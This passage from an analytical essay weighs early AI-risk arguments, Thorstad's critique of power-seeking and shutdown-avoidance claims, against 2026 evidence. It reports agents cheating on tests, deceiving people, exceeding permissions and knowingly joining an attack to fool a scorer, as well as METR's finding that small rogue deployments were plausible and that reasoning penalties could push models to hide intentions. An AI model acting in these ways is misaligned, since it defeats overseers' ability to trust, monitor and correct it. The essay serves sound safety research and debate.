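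Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the new training wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* describes a rival theory, that general misalignment is easier for the model to learn, and more stable, than bad behaviour confined to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) points out that nobody can properly compare these theories because each is based on different models, data and training methods. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. If so, "emergent misalignment" may cover several different effects.

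The size of the effect is also uncertain. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Some of what they count as misalignment may be a general loss of ability.

Critics of early research can say that in this case years of theorising missed an important failure, which researchers found by experimenting on real models. Defenders can say that the case shows why a list of known dangers is never complete. It is a reason to give some probability to failures that nobody has thought of, but it isn't evidence of how many of those failures lead to catastrophe.

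### Misunderstood instructions

Other early warnings involved machines that take instructions too literally. In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they usually understand what people mean. Warnings that depend on a machine misunderstanding a request therefore fit today's systems badly.

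A defender can answer that a system may understand people's wishes without acting on them. GPT-4o described what it would do in an imaginary case, with nothing to gain by cheating. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a hard task and a reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that those agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions but joined it anyway. For systems like these, the danger of misunderstanding looks smaller than many people feared, but there does look to be a real danger that a system will understand what people want and still act against it.

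### Thorstad's case against catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad's main target is the instrumental convergence thesis. He distinguishes claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

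People who warn of an AI catastrophe often argue that developers are likely to release misaligned systems. Thorstad agrees that slight misalignment is likely. A system that gives a little too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or so much weight to something else that nothing could outweigh it. The usual examples of misalignment are much milder. One system, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

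He also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign five different values to these states at random, being switched off has the highest value in only 20% of cases, so the agent has a reason to avoid it in the other 80%. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most ways of assigning values, states that leave more options open give an agent more power.

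Thorstad first objects that an agent can want to keep its options open without wanting to disempower anyone. For example, an agent that wants to save whales has reason to avoid being switched off, to keep its options open.

He then imagines replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. With ten such states and the four other original states, the best state is in Dreamland in 10 of 14 cases, or 71%. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because the agent would see that the ten states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents do.

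Thorstad's last objection is that we can't infer how likely a set of values is from the number of possible sets. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. The opposite preferences are possible, but his upbringing made them unlikely. Training likewise makes some values much more probable than others in an AI system.

I think this last objection is the most important one for the theorem, but it assumes that training reliably produces roughly the intended values. Emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt this, since training on a narrow set of examples shifted a model's behaviour broadly in a direction nobody had asked for. The Hugging Face agents also came closer to robbing the bank in Thorstad's example than Thorstad himself would. Neither case comes close to what the last claim on his list describes.

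*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. It points out that he mainly shows a lack of support for catastrophic power-seeking and doesn't offer a comprehensive case against it. But it agrees that, 17 years after Omohundro's paper, there is still no satisfactory general proof that agents with many different goals would seek power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the claim that advanced systems will resist being switched off, with catastrophic results. It finds that the theoretical argument needs substantial extra assumptions and the argument from observed behaviour needs substantially more evidence.

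Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to treat catastrophic power-seeking as the default. But an unproven danger can still be real, so they can't support a probability as low as the one in five million he gave when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He draws the more modest conclusion that the argument for this danger should be as strong as the policies people base on it.

### How far along the chain the evidence reaches

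Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. In the Hugging Face incident, which happened after the report, the agents were mainly trying to fool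 a scorer.

| Condition | Evidence by late 2026 | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems act on aims that nobody intended | Cheating on tests, emergent misalignment | Whether superintelligent systems would do the same |
| They seek power over people | Agents took access they were not allowed to have | Extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios |
| People fail to correct them | Small rogue deployments were plausible | One that survives a determined effort to stop it |
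| Humanity permanently loses control | None | Any case |

METR's evidence has limits. The companies could withdraw without public notice, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it couldn't solidly defend the claim and didn't need it for its conclusions. METR also expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months, so its findings about early 2026 may be out of date.

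Evidence for an early condition may do little to support the whole prediction. Suppose you give 10% credence to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. You would have given a 95% chance that today's systems cheat on tests if that view is right, and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Seeing them cheat raises your credence only to 11.7%, because you thought cheating was likely either way.

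Now suppose the chance that agents would have tried to gain lasting power by now was 50% on the pessimistic view and 5% on the optimistic view. Seeing such an attempt would raise your credence in the pessimistic view from 10% to 53%, while not seeing one would lower it to 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones. An observation matters most when the two sides gave it very different probabilities in advance, but few people wrote such probabilities down before 2020.

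### Which early research people could use

The 2016 paper also considered how to train a system when people have no time to check everything it does. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the score a person would give, and use its predictions where scores were missing. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published a working version. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned from the predictions. Developers later adapted this method to train chatbots.

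Judged by its use, this is a clear success for early research, but it is harder to say how much it has reduced the risk. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a learned score could itself be vulnerable to reward hacking, because the model that predicts the score may predict an absurdly high one for some strange behaviour.

Abstract work on idealised agents has achieved less. Turner's theorems gave researchers a precise definition of power to argue about, which let Thorstad make more specific objections. But he and the more sympathetic *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* agree that such work has not yet proved what it was meant to prove. It might still become useful if future systems resemble ideal agents more closely than today's language models do. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they expected almost any advanced system to raise, so developers may still need their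 theory even though they haven't needed it so far.

Some of the most useful safety work of 2026 is possible because today's most capable models work through hard problems in written language, which early researchers did not plan for. People can read this reasoning and often catch the models misbehaving. Amodei and colleagues listed ten ways to deal with reward hacking, and none involved reading a system's reasoning. One of the ten was to penalise a system for planning to tamper with its score. METR now praises OpenAI for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning, because such penalties would put pressure on the models to hide their intentions.

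Another of the ten suggested remedies was careful engineering, including a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates the agent from whatever computes its reward. Amodei and colleagues said careful engineering would not catch every bug. A decade later, OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared internal service, and a reader of Cotra's essay asked why the company hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connections. Researchers had suggested this remedy long before the danger appeared, and the hard part was applying it thoroughly enough.
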